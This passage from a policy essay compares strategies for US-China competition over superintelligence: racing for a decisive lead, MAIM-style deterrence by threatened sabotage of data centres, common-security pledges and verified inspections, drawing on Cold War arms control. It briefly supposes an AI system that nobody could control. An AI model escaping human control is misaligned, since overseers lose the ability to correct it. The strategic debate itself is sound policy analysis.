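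The strategy is also most dangerous when it is closest to working. NATO's missiles probably helped to bring about the INF Treaty, so bargaining from strength can succeed. But the Soviet Union could still destroy the United States during the talks. A decisive lead in AI would be meant to end that kind of vulnerability, which gives a rival a reason to attack before the race is won, as Katzke and Futerman describe. Rendall and colleagues believe that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American attempt to win the race could push China into it.

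It is also hard for a country to promise that it will be generous after it wins. Delaney suggests that American developers could give their AI systems a rule against helping to overthrow foreign governments. He doubts that Washington would accept such a limit, and China would have to be sure that nobody could remove the rule later.

### What common security adds and takes away

A state that threatens sabotage makes clear what its rival should avoid, but not what the rival would get in return. If the United States threatened Chinese projects while pursuing superintelligence itself, stopping would not make China safer. Common security adds a limit that binds both states.

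It can also weaken the threat. Mazarr would have the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would also disperse and harden its data centres, improve its intelligence about the other, and keep up in AI so that neither felt desperate. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and over many steps, so no single moment would justify an attack. This resembles Møller's non-offensive defence, since a hardened data centre threatens nobody. But if the two countries later agreed to limit AI, the promise would rule out attack as a way of enforcing the limit.

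MAIM depends on data centres being open to attack, while Mazarr wants them protected. The 1972 treaty on missile defence resembles MAIM in leaving both sides exposed, but it was meant to remove any advantage from striking first, whereas exposed data centres would make a first strike easier. Mazarr is right that MAIM inverts the logic of mutual assured destruction, although the purpose of both is to prevent a bid for supremacy.

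Mueller finds some measures that serve both approaches. Governments can get better at tracing covert attacks and repair damage faster without making a rival less safe. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a strategy based on resilience rather than on winning or slowing the race. It doesn't need China's consent, but it would leave each country free to build a system that nobody could control.

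### Threats as a route to joint control

Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM will hold for some years, until states can move to a system they can verify. They doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt unless someone could detect and stop violations. The threat of sabotage would give governments a reason to open their data centres to inspection, and inspection would make mistaken attacks less likely.

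Delaney describes a version of deterrence in which the United States and China slowly develop advanced AI together, each still able to sabotage the other if it broke away. He argues that a China worried enough to attack American projects would probably accept limits on its own projects. He warns that without reliable verification, each side would be tempted to break out first. He therefore recommends research on verification whether governments prefer MAIM or an American lead.

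Inspections may be harder to obtain under threat than he and Hendrycks hope, because a register of data centres would also be a list of targets, and an inspector's report of a violation could become a reason to bomb a data centre. Governments could reduce this danger by agreeing on milder responses to early violations, such as shutting down one site under joint supervision.

Cold War experience gives some reason to think threats and cooperation can coexist. The Palme Commission accepted deterrence as a temporary measure, and Soviet and American inspectors later counted missiles in each other's countries while both governments kept thousands of warheads ready. But the commission particularly opposed weapons that could destroy the other side's forces in a first strike, because they made leaders afraid to wait. MAIM would need a similar ability against data centres. Losing a data centre would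 not leave a country defenceless the way losing its missiles would, unless its armed forces depended on the AI running there.
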